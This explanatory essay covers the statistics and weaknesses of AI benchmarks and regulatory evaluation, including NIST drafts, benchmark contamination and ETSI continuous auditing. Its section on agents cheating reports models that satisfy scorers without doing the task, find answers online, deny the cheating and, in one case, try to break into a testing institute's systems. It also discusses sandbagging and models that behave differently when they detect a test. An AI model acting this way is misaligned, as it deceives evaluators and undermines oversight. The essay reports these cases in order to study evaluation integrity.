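Suppose the tax assistant gets 80% of its 198 questions right. Its score on another 198 questions of the same kind would probably be slightly different, and the standard error measures how much the score typically varies. NIST's *New Report* gives the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. If each answer is marked right or wrong, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.4. Dividing that by the square root of 198 gives a standard error of about 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

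A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 74.4% to 85.6%. If an evaluator calculated such intervals for many tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. This one includes values on both sides of the 75% legal threshold, so by this standard the test can't show whether the assistant meets it.

Because of that doubt, a regulator would have to decide who has the burden of proof. If the company must prove that its assistant is good enough, it needs at least 160 right answers, or 80.8%, to put the whole interval above 75%. If the regulator must prove that the assistant is too weak, it can act only when the company gets 135 or fewer right, about 68%. Any result from 136 to 159 would prove neither, so the outcome would depend on which side had to prove its case.

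The choice of formula could also decide whether the assistant passes. Since the regulator only needs to know whether accuracy is above 75%, it might use a one-sided 95% limit, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645. The lower limit would then be 75.3%, and the assistant would pass. But it would fail under the Wilson interval, another common formula, which gives a one-sided lower limit of 74.9%. A law with a threshold needs to fix the calculation in advance, or the company will be tempted to choose the method after seeing the score.

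The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to address evaluation for certification, since companies and authorities increasingly use evaluation results for regulatory compliance and insurance. The request seems sensible, because a developer choosing between two models can tolerate an inconclusive result much more easily than an authority that must issue or refuse a certificate.

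More questions would reduce the uncertainty. With about 250 questions, a score of 80% would put the lower end of the two-sided interval above 75%. But an assistant whose true accuracy is 80% will score below that about half the time, so a test of 250 questions would give it only an even chance of passing. Raising that chance to four in five would take about 500 questions. Evaluators can do this calculation, known as a power analysis, before running the test, and NAAIMES recommends it.

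The company's score will be less precise if it uses some of the questions to improve its prompt. NAAIMES says evaluators should keep the final test questions separate from those they use for tuning, because they may otherwise fit the prompt to particular questions. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test. That would leave roughly 40 to 59 of the tax assistant's 198 questions for testing. A score of 80% on 50 questions has a standard error of 5.7 points and an interval from about 69% to 91%, which is of little use to a regulator with a threshold of 75%. The company would do better to write extra questions for tuning.

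### These questions, or all questions of this kind?

The calculation so far has treated the 198 questions as a sample of all similar tax questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3 and a companion to the draft guide, distinguishes two possible targets for such a calculation. They are benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

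If the law required 75% on these 198 questions, an assistant that always gave the same answers and scored 80% would certainly pass, because there would be nothing left to estimate. But taxpayers will ask other questions, so a legislator who wants to protect them should care about generalized accuracy. An evaluator who reports only "80%, plus or minus 5.6" doesn't tell the reader whether the figure is meant to describe accuracy on these questions or generalized accuracy.

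Asking each question several times affects the two measures differently. The uncertainty in the tax assistant's score comes partly from differences in difficulty between questions and partly from inconsistent answers to the same question. The total variance of a single answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose 0.10 of this comes from differences between questions and 0.06 from inconsistency. If the company asks every question ten times, the variance from inconsistency falls to 0.006. The standard error of generalized accuracy becomes the square root of 0.106 / 198, or 2.3 points, and the interval starts at about 75.5%, so the same assistant now passes with the same average score.

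A hundred attempts per question would barely improve on this, because they wouldn't add new questions. For accuracy on the benchmark itself, the only source of error is inconsistency between attempts, so ten attempts per question would reduce the standard error to about 0.6 points.

### Separating ability from difficulty

Keller and colleagues also use a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, with p as the chance that a model answers a question correctly, it is:

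log(p / (1 − p)) = model's ability + question's effect

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Each AI model has one ability, and each question has a random effect, positive for an easy question and negative for a hard one. "Random" means the statistician treats these effects as draws from a larger population of questions, usually with a bell-shaped distribution around zero.

Suppose the tax assistant has an ability of 1.39. On a question of average difficulty, its odds of success are 4 to 1, or 80%. On a harder question with an effect of −1, the log-odds fall to 0.39 and the chance of success to about 60%. On an easier question with an effect of +1, the chance is about 92%. The harder question lowers the chance of success by more than the easier one raises it, so the assistant's generalized accuracy is below 80%. If the question effects have a standard deviation of 1, it is about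 76%.

Psychologists use closely related statistical models, called item response theory, to separate students' ability from the difficulty of exam questions. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) applies a version that also estimates how sharply each question separates strong language models from weak ones. It uses results from 1,000 models, many of them close relatives, on 14,042 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Two random halves of the models produced almost the same difficulty estimates (correlation 0.99). An evaluator with results from many models can therefore measure question difficulty well, at least for models like those in the sample.

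### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the ordinary averages but had narrower intervals. The simple formula's intervals were valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so one model could be reliably better on these questions without evidence that it was better at science questions of that kind in general.

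The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed. The method provides some ways to check them, but a company near a legal threshold would have an incentive to choose whichever assumptions let it pass. A regulator could accept the mixed model but require the company to publish its data so that others can repeat the analysis.

The method can also reveal faults in a benchmark. In GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found a stronger relationship in 500 mathematics problems, whose estimated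 difficulty generally rose with human ratings. A regulator shouldn't assume that a model which passes "expert" questions will also pass the ones people consider easy.

Models can have the same average score on two tasks but make different patterns of errors. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. When a question was repeated, the models answered more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, where inconsistent answers accounted for more of the variation. Results on the table task varied more from one question to another. A company could more easily predict the table errors and send those questions to a person.

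Statistical models of this kind can also compare one AI model with another. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) had language models answer yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. It found no strong evidence that four of the models, including the small models Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, differed from the reference model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A small test would miss most real differences, so failing to find one doesn't prove that models are equal. A developer arguing that its model lacks the EU AI Act's "high-impact capabilities" would therefore have to show that it is worse than the most advanced models.

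### What the AI institutes agreed, and what they left out

According to the Princeton researchers, the draft guide's last practices, which cover reporting, are to share the details and data and to qualify any claims. NIST asks evaluators to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the average, and calls releasing transcripts an emerging practice. A qualified claim about the tax assistant would state the score, the interval, the number of attempts, the tools and the kind of questions, and wouldn't say simply that "the assistant is accurate".

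Publishing a benchmark in full carries a risk when its questions are dangerous. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a Canadian proposal to publish as much as possible but withhold material such as questions about chemical weapons.

The NAAIMES guide, which the network completed in July 2026, covers much the same ground as NIST's draft. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They agreed that evaluators should set their objectives in advance, record their settings, keep full logs, label each version of a test and report uncertainty. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that in February they had also agreed that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings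 and that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures.

The July guide covers existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It excludes red-teaming, assessments that need a specialist's judgement, studies of whether AI makes people more capable, and open-world evaluations, a newer approach. It also excludes tests of how a model is inclined to behave, such as those that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and gives no advice on building new tests. The network says much of its advice still applies to AI agents, but it refers evaluators elsewhere for the additional problems agents raise and plans to give agents particular attention next.

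The most important omission for regulators is how to interpret the results. Two evaluators could follow every step, both report 80% for the tax assistant, and still disagree about whether it is safe to release. The network also hasn't agreed on which steps matter most when money is short, so a small testing firm might skip the repeated attempts that a regulator would want.

### What a well-run benchmark does well

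Benchmarks are better for comparing models than for proving that one clears a threshold. Suppose the company's assistant gets 158 questions right and a rival gets 146, a difference of 6.1 percentage points. If the two had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.2 points, too large to show which is better. But they answered the same questions, so the difference depends only on those that one got right and the other got wrong. If the company's assistant alone was right on 16 and the rival alone on 4, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.7 to 10.4 points. The test can therefore show that the company's assistant is better at this kind of question, even though it can't show that either assistant's accuracy is above 75%.

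Other people can repeat such a comparison if they have the questions and settings. In the summer of 2026, NIST began the AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme to run models on data they haven't seen. Defense One (2026) reports that the programme provides common data, metrics and scoring, and starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Shared data and scoring methods remove some of a developer's freedom to choose flattering settings. NIST warned against reading too much into the early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*).

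A benchmark also costs little to run once it exists. Five attempts at 198 questions produce 990 answers, and marking them with a program costs far less than following taxpayers for a year. The company can repeat the test after every change to the model or the prompt. If the assistant confuses gross and net income in 30 questions, the company can correct the error before any taxpayer files a return based on its advice.

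## What have government and standards bodies found wrong with current benchmarking?

A benchmark may be faulty, so an evaluator who follows every step of NIST's guide can still get a misleading score. The broadest official survey of these faults is a review by Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They collected about 110 papers and articles from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, and sorted the criticisms into nine overlapping problems.

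The researchers started from a 2021 paper about benchmarks that claim to measure general ability, rather than searching databases by keyword. They followed its references and the later works that cited it, then did the same for each relevant paper they found. They kept publications mainly about the faults of benchmarks and generally left out papers that introduced new benchmarks. This method is good at finding different kinds of criticism, but it can't show how common each fault is, because the researchers were looking for criticism.

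The review isn't EU policy, and under its disclaimer nobody should treat its views as the European Commission's own. But in *AI benchmarking* (2025), the Commission's Joint Research Centre presented the nine problems to the public as reasons for caution.

### Poor data and missing records

It is often hard to find out who made a benchmark's dataset, when and how. Eriksson and colleagues partly blame the low status of data work among machine-learning researchers, who get more recognition for building models. Reuse makes a dataset's history even harder to follow. In a 2021 study of prominent computer-vision papers, more than 70% of the benchmark datasets came from other fields.

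In a 2019 study, a model appeared to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs used to train it showed a chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment, and the model had learned to recognise the drain. When the researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. The test score did not show that the model worked best on patients who had already been diagnosed and so needed it least.

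Better records would help, but nobody can document a flaw they haven't noticed. NIST has drafted templates for documenting datasets and models, and took comments on them until 16 September 2026, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to publish enough for others to understand the results and use them responsibly. The developers of the X-ray model did not know about the drains, and someone would have had to look at the images to find them.

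### Tests that measure the wrong thing

The X-ray model's test also lacked construct validity, meaning it did not measure what it claimed to measure. Eriksson and colleagues found that many benchmark designers never clearly define what they want to measure. For example, a 2021 analysis of four fairness benchmarks for language models found that their designers had left contested ideas such as "stereotype" and "offensive language" undefined. Professional exams have a different weakness. A high mark on a bar exam is poor evidence of a language model's legal skill, because models are good at exam questions but answering them is a small part of a lawyer's work.

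A more important problem for regulators is that a higher safety score may only reflect a more capable model. A 2024 study found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose closely in line with models' general ability. A developer could therefore train a more capable model and advertise its higher "safety" score even though severe biases remained, a practice the study called "safetywashing". Ability and safety do overlap, since a model can be dangerous simply because it misunderstands instructions. A regulator could check whether a safety benchmark measures anything that a general test of ability doesn't.

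Benchmark designers also seldom consider social context, according to the review, including who will use the results and what a system's intended users need. A 2023 study compared the available clinical benchmarks with what medical practitioners wanted from AI. Most of the benchmarks did not meet the practitioners' needs, and there were none for the tasks they wanted most urgently.

American civil-rights groups found a similar gap in housing. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) used NIST's draft guide to plan a test of whether language models steer home buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of race. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA and 17 other organisations told NIST that the most important decisions come at the start, when the evaluator chooses what to measure. An evaluator who doesn't set out to look for discrimination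 can do everything else correctly and still miss it.

The groups want NIST to recommend two kinds of test for systems in areas such as housing, lending and employment. A test for disparate treatment changes only a protected characteristic. For example, a model should suggest the same houses to two buyers with the same income and preferences but different races. A test for disparate impact compares results across whole groups, and can catch a model that isn't given a buyer's race but relies on postcodes that correlate with race. The letter doesn't report how the models scored, so it is stronger evidence that existing benchmarks omit housing discrimination than that any particular model discriminates.

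NFHA staff who checked the raw answers by hand found invented information and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. They also worried that the company behind the model that did the scoring could retire it, which would break the evaluation. Partly for this reason, the groups want contingency plans for replacing a scoring model and mandatory monitoring of high-stakes systems after release.

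The researchers at Princeton University made a different objection to NIST's draft, saying that benchmarks almost always measure accuracy and neglect reliability. Two agents that each complete 90% of their tasks get the same accuracy score, even though one might fail by returning an answer in the wrong format and the other by deleting a company's database. When the researchers read transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, they found that the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which the accuracy score could not have shown.

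They also found that most agents can't tell which tasks they will get wrong, so a company can't count on an agent to ask for help. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough if a person checks its work, but not if it acts alone. The researchers asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective and to report separately on an agent's consistency, its response to changed conditions, its ability to predict its failures, and the harm those failures cause. They pointed to aviation, where a system must meet a reliability target based on the consequences of failure. Nobody has set comparable targets for AI agents, so a regulator with all four results would still have to decide how much unreliability to accept.

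### Putting people back into the test

NIST has tried to supply some of the missing context. In its ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) pilot, NIST (2025) combined three ways of testing chatbots. It sent them fixed prompts, much like a very small benchmark, had red-teamers try to make them break their rules, and asked ordinary testers to use them for realistic tasks, which it calls field testing. Annotators then labelled 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

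The table shows NIST's example scores for three applications, where 10 is the highest risk. NIST warns against comparing scores between applications because each had a different task, but readers can compare the three scores for a single application.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that must avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
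| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The fixed-prompt results made the travel planner and the TV guide look safer than they did in field testing, and the meal planner more dangerous. Part of the difference could come from the questionnaires, which count towards the field-testing score but have no equivalent for fixed prompts. However, the pattern remains on the annotators' labels alone. The travel planner's score rises from 0.72 with fixed prompts to 3.06 in field testing, while the meal planner's falls from 6.30 to 3.56.

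The pilot was small. The TV guide had only three fixed prompts, and a longer list might have come closer to the field results. In 111 of the 741 cases in which human annotators considered whether an application had broken its rules, they said they could not tell.

ARIA also doesn't solve the problem of construct validity. NIST used TV spoilers as a stand-in for private, proprietary or dangerous information. This made the test harmless to run, but a chatbot that refuses to reveal the end of a series might still reveal a patient's diagnosis. Singapore AISI reports that government testing institutes broadly agree tests should represent a system's purpose, its setting and its real users. By that standard, a hospital would need to test its own chatbot with its own staff.

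### A narrow range of tests

Most benchmarks use text, usually in English, although newer models also work with images, sound and video. Eriksson and colleagues found few benchmarks that cover privacy or copyright, and almost none that test whether a system accepts correction. Designers also tend to test one model at a time, so they learn little about how AI systems interact. A single score doesn't show how a model fails, which is what a safety regulator most needs to know.

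NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework is partly a response to this problem. An organisation using it chooses its own objectives, then combines several "events" and "tools" to collect data on them. For example, a Polish hospital could test a dictation system on recorded Polish speech, have staff try to confuse it, and observe doctors using it on a ward. ANSI, which coordinates American standards, contrasts the framework with one-size-fits-all tests.

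With that freedom, a second hospital could design a different assessment, and the two couldn't easily compare results. An organisation that sets its own objectives can also leave out the ones it expects to fail, and a software vendor would have an obvious reason to do so. NIST closed the comment period on 6 October 2026, so the details may change.

According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's draft guide notes that benchmarks work best on structured tasks with stable, verifiable answers. They are less useful when the task is subjective, changes over time, or has a human participant. Many uses that worry regulators, such as deciding who gets an interview, are of this second kind.

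### Commercial motives and habit

Companies use benchmark scores to attract customers and investors, and can spend heavily to get high ones. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to score well on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Researchers have little reason to publish weaknesses in their own models when journals and conferences reward top scores. Industry's share of the largest AI models grew from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, and benchmarks that need a lot of data and computing power favour the companies that have both.

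Governments now use some of these companies' tests. FedScoop describes DualChem, the chemistry benchmark from Scale AI and CAISI, as a way to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models. Companies often have the expertise to write such benchmarks, so an agency shouldn't reject one just because a company wrote it. But an agency that relies on one should know who paid for it and whether its author does business with the developers whose models it ranks.

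Habit can also keep a poor benchmark in use. A new benchmark often appears alongside a new model, and if the model becomes popular, other researchers use the same test to compare results. One of the best-known test images in computing, "Lena", was part of a Playboy centrefold from November 1972, and according to the most credible account, researchers chose it because somebody happened to walk in with the magazine when they needed a picture. Established tests are hard to replace. A 2022 study of 3,765 benchmarks found that only a small minority had come into wide use.

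Eriksson and colleagues warn against judging a benchmark's quality by its citation count, as regulators might. Many influential benchmarks never went through rigorous peer review. Others, such as the criminal justice datasets that computer scientists use to compare fairness techniques, suit research on methods but not decisions about people. None of NIST's recent programmes deals directly with this problem.

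### When the model has seen the answers

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The simplest way to score well on a benchmark is to know the questions in advance. Models can learn them by accident through data contamination, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text and many benchmarks are online.

Suppose 60 of the 198 questions in the tax assistant's test had appeared in its training data with their answers. If the assistant reproduced those 60 answers and got 70% of the other questions right, it would score about 79% and pass the 75% threshold. But it would correctly answer only 70% of the new questions taxpayers asked. A confidence interval wouldn't reveal this problem because it accounts only for chance variation in the score.

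In 2023, for example, researchers gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added after that date. Few developers gave outsiders the information they needed to judge such effects. Eriksson and colleagues report that in an October 2024 study of 30 models, only nine came with information about overlap between training and test data.

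Outsiders also had trouble repeating the tests. Of 24 leading language-model benchmarks that researchers examined in 2024, only four came with scripts for replicating the results. At most ten included repeated evaluations or reported statistical significance. Practice may have improved since then.

Contamination has helped to discredit SWE-bench Verified, one of the most prominent benchmarks in the industry. It has 500 tasks, drawn from 12 open-source Python projects, in which a model must fix real software faults. People checked the tasks before release. OpenAI released this version of SWE-bench in August 2024 and stopped recommending it in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

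The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It examined tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks. If those include all the faulty ones, only about 13 of its failures would be due to the model's limited ability.

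Tests that reject correct solutions also make very high scores suspicious, because the easiest way to pass them may be to remember the particular solution they expect. A score well above 84% could therefore reflect contamination as much as skill. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The company deserves some credit for publicly criticising a test it had promoted, but the case also shows how long such faults can go unnoticed. OpenAI had tried to remove unfair tests from the older benchmark in 2024, and developers then used it to advertise their models for a year and a half.

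NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) is meant to prevent contamination by using secret test data. Organisations submit original data that nobody else can access, together with a task for the models. When it launched on 24 July, AITE had three tests and results from one model (NIST, 2026). NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tests in four phases but has not set dates for the phases. It will publish a leaderboard with each model's scores and their uncertainty.

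Keeping the questions secret makes it much harder for a developer to train on them, but it also means outsiders can't look for wrong answers in the key or another flaw like the chest drain, so they have to trust NIST to check. The programme is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay away. It also has few datasets, so it doesn't solve the problem of narrow scope.

### Agents that cheat during the test

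Even when a benchmark's answers are kept out of the training data, an agent may be able to find them during the test. CAISI used an AI tool to search the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes two kinds. Some agents found information that gave away the solution, for instance on the internet. Others satisfied the automatic scorer without really doing the task.

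On three benchmarks, the share of logs in which an agent succeeded by cheating ranged from 0.1% to 4.8%, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. These are minimum figures, because the tool may have missed some cases. A rate of 0.1% would hardly affect a comparison, but 4.8%, found on CAISI's own version of a cybersecurity benchmark, could easily change the ranking of two similar models. Other evaluators have measured larger effects. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* gives the example of a test by Scale AI in which models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks.

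NIST counts a shortcut as cheating even if the instructions did not forbid it and the model could not have inferred that it was unwelcome. This definition suits the purpose of testing, because an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can find a security flaw learns nothing about that if the model found the answer online. Cheating also puts models that follow the spirit of the instructions at a disadvantage.

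In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked had attempted to cheat in cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. That rate isn't comparable with CAISI's figures because the UK institute counted attempts, while CAISI counted successes.

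When asked about the cheating, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In one test that was unsolvable because UK AISI had set it up wrongly, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Evaluators therefore have to secure the test environment as well as the answers.

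The evidence conflicts on whether models will cheat more as they become more capable. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. The British institute saw no clear trend and suspects that how developers train a model matters more than its ability. Both findings could be right, since the institute compared few models and most of its tasks could be solved without cheating.

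Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation. Hamin and Edelman advise evaluators to read transcripts, close loopholes, state the rules clearly and agree on which tools an agent may use. The British institute reviews transcripts by hand for every result it publishes, and as far as it knows, no cheating has inflated those results. But manual review takes time that a regulator may not have before a release.

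### Models that hold back

A model can also score too low because of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in an evaluation. A developer might want this if a high score would bring stricter regulation. In a 2024 experiment that Eriksson and colleagues describe, researchers instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while performing normally on harmless questions. The researchers also trained models to hide particular abilities. The experiment shows that sandbagging is possible but doesn't show that any developer has used it to avoid regulation.

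A model that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, could change its behaviour without being instructed to. The review cites experiments from 2024 showing that, under some conditions, models can pretend to share safety goals or hide their real abilities and aims. Neither the review nor the British study of cheating measured how often models recognise an ordinary benchmark, so it is hard to say how far existing scores are wrong for this reason.

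The danger is greatest in tests of behaviour. If all of ACME's 1,000 artificial support tickets contained an obviously invented phone number, a model that recognised them as a test might remove every number, then repeat customers' real numbers a week later. Keeping the questions secret would not prevent this, because a question the model has never seen can still look like a test. More realistic tickets would help, as would comparing the test results with logs of the assistant in use.

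A result with no violations needs support from other evidence if the model may have detected that it was being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. If the model breaks the rules under those conditions, the evaluator has still learned something important.

### Saturation and unforeseen risks

Many popular benchmarks date from before people used language models through chat, and some are now saturated, meaning that leading models get nearly every question right. If two models score 98% and 99% on 198 questions, they differ by only two answers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, performance would grow eightfold in two years, which is a short time to write a benchmark, validate it and put it into a regulation.

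Saturation is a serious problem for comparing models but less so for enforcing a minimum standard. If a law required assistants to keep personal data out of 99% of their answers, the regulator would want every product to pass. But rules for the most advanced models, such as the EU's, depend on telling those models apart, which is difficult with saturated benchmarks.

The last of the nine problems is that people can't write tests for risks they haven't thought of. In 2023, researchers found that ChatGPT would output several megabytes of its training data, some of it sensitive, when told to repeat a single word forever. Existing safety tests had not revealed this weakness. Safety updates can also introduce new faults, so developers can't assume that earlier test results still hold.

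A test may miss even a known risk if it gives the model too little computing power. The British institute warned in July that evaluators may in this way underestimate what a model can do in a cyberattack, as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports. A finding that a model cannot do something should therefore state how much computing power the test used, since a determined attacker might use more.

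NIST's November draft on "SI-driven uplift", open for comment until 22 February, concerns the gap between a model's answers and what people can do with them. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also applies to the systems involved in present-day incidents. An uplift study typically compares people who do a task with AI and people who do it without. It can show whether a model that scores high on biology questions would help a beginner in a laboratory, a question much closer to the risk that a government cares about.

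Uplift studies go out of date too. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined transcripts from a 2025 study in which beginners used language models for laboratory work. The models had often given incorrect advice, and newer ones gave better advice. The 2025 result may therefore be weak evidence about models released a year later. Repeating the study for every new model would be slow and expensive, but an evaluator could compare each model's advice with the old transcripts and repeat the laboratory work with people when the advice has clearly improved.

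### Deciding which benchmarks to trust

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are currently unsuited to giving policymakers the assurance they want about safety and capability, whether alone or as the main evidence. The case against using them alone is very strong, since cheating, contamination and untested risks can each make a dangerous model look safe. Whether they should be the main evidence depends more on the system. A good benchmark on secret data might reasonably be the main evidence for a narrow task with stable, checkable answers, such as matching fingerprints. Eriksson and colleagues' conclusion seems right for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses.

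They want a standard way to judge whether a benchmark is trustworthy enough for a particular use, rather than a single official benchmark. Their criteria include good documentation, a clear definition of the task, attention to different cultures, realistic conditions, protection against gaming, and information about errors as well as successes. They also suggest using other methods alongside benchmarks, such as red-teaming and paying people who find faults.

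No such standard exists yet. When NIST released its draft guide in January, it said that consistent practices for AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". SWE-bench Verified also suggests that regulators should set a date for rechecking any benchmark they approve. In August 2024 it had a clear task, real software faults and human checks, and might well have been approved, but eighteen months later its own publisher had abandoned it.

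## How does continuous auditing work, step by step?

ETSI set out a full procedure for continuous auditing in January 2026 in its technical specification TS 104 008, which is also the source of the support-ticket example. *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes it as the first specification that lets companies track legal requirements for AI continuously and automatically. Fraunhofer FOKUS played a key role in drafting the specification, so its description is not neutral.

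Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* gives six to twelve months as the usual interval between audits. A company that updates its model every two weeks could release about a dozen unaudited versions in six months. ETSI's continuous auditing method has six phases. People do most of the work in the first two, when they decide what to check and how, and software then runs the other four in a loop.

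### Choosing the requirements

ETSI calls the first phase scoping. ACME, the imaginary company behind the ticket assistant, lists the laws, standards, contracts and internal policies that apply to its product. If two of them conflict, the law comes first, then harmonised standards, then industry practice and company policy. For the ticket assistant, ETSI derives a single goal from Article 15 of the EU AI Act and the rule on data protection by design in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The goal is to keep clear-text personal data out of the assistant's outputs and logs.

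A requirement can enter the process only if ACME can derive a measurement from it and repeat that measurement. This is straightforward for leaks of phone numbers, but harder for a rule that competent staff must oversee the system. Software could count how often support agents edit the drafts, but it couldn't measure whether they understood what they were approving, so ACME would have to check that another way.

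ETSI also sets conditions that a company must meet before it starts auditing. ACME needs people who understand both the law and the model, equipment for continuous monitoring, and a named person with the authority to accept risks or pay to reduce them. A small company might find it harder to meet these conditions than to carry out the audit.

### Turning a rule into a measurement

In the second phase, operationalisation, ACME translates its goal into something a computer can check. It starts with broad qualities, here privacy and accountability, and identifies the risks to each. It then writes a requirement for each risk, a metric for each requirement, and a method for measuring each metric.

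ACME checks the ticket assistant's leak rate against the 0.5% limit using one program that recognises people's names and another that searches for patterns typical of email addresses and phone numbers. It keeps the evidence for 180 days. ACME records all these choices in a machine-readable file, which configures the auditing software.

Some components may come from other companies. If ACME rents its language model from a supplier, its software can query the supplier's audit results and include them in the assessment. ETSI calls this a "chain of assurance". ACME would then depend on limits that the supplier chose, perhaps for a different use.

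The specification also lets a company remove a risk from the assessment by deciding to accept it. For example, ACME could accept the risk that summaries omit a customer's main complaint, and the assistant could keep passing every audit while doing its main job badly. A regulator who receives the results should therefore also ask for the list of accepted risks.

Before the loop starts, stakeholders review and approve the file. They repeat the review only after a significant change to the system, its data or the requirements. ETSI defines a stakeholder as anyone with an interest in the system but doesn't specify whose approval is necessary.

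Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, argues that this approval is itself a one-off audit. The software can compare the leak rate with 0.5% every week for years, but that doesn't show whether 0.5% is a sensible limit or whether the scanner recognises Polish names. Brown thinks an independent professional has to judge both, and should do so again at set intervals. Brown runs a company that sells such reviews, but the argument is sound, because every later result depends on choices that the loop doesn't test.

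### The automated loop

Once the file is in place, the software gathers evidence, which can include logs, samples of the assistant's outputs, model weights, settings, records of changes and incident reports. Some of this evidence contains the needed measurement, while some requires a further test to produce it. The software then compares each measurement with its limit and records any failure as a finding.

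Next, it produces a report with a status of compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. If a result misses its limit, ETSI requires the company to revoke or adjust the status. ACME's developers see the full report, a regulator sees the status and how the results relate to the law, and customers see a public summary. In the last phase, ACME repairs the fault, and the next round of measurements shows whether the repair worked.

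ETSI based these phases on ISO 19011, the international guidelines for auditing management systems.

| Phase | Continuous audit under ETSI's specification | Ordinary audit under ISO 19011 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The company keeps a standing list, ready before any cycle | Auditors identify the criteria for each audit |
| Planning | The company sets metrics and limits and configures the software | Auditors plan the scope and methods around the main risks |
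| Evidence | Software collects files automatically | Auditors interview staff, observe work and read documents |
| Findings | Software compares results with limits | Auditors compare evidence with the criteria, often using judgement |
| Report | The status can change after every cycle | Auditors issue a formal report at the end |
| Follow-up | The next cycle tests the repair | Auditors check the repair separately |

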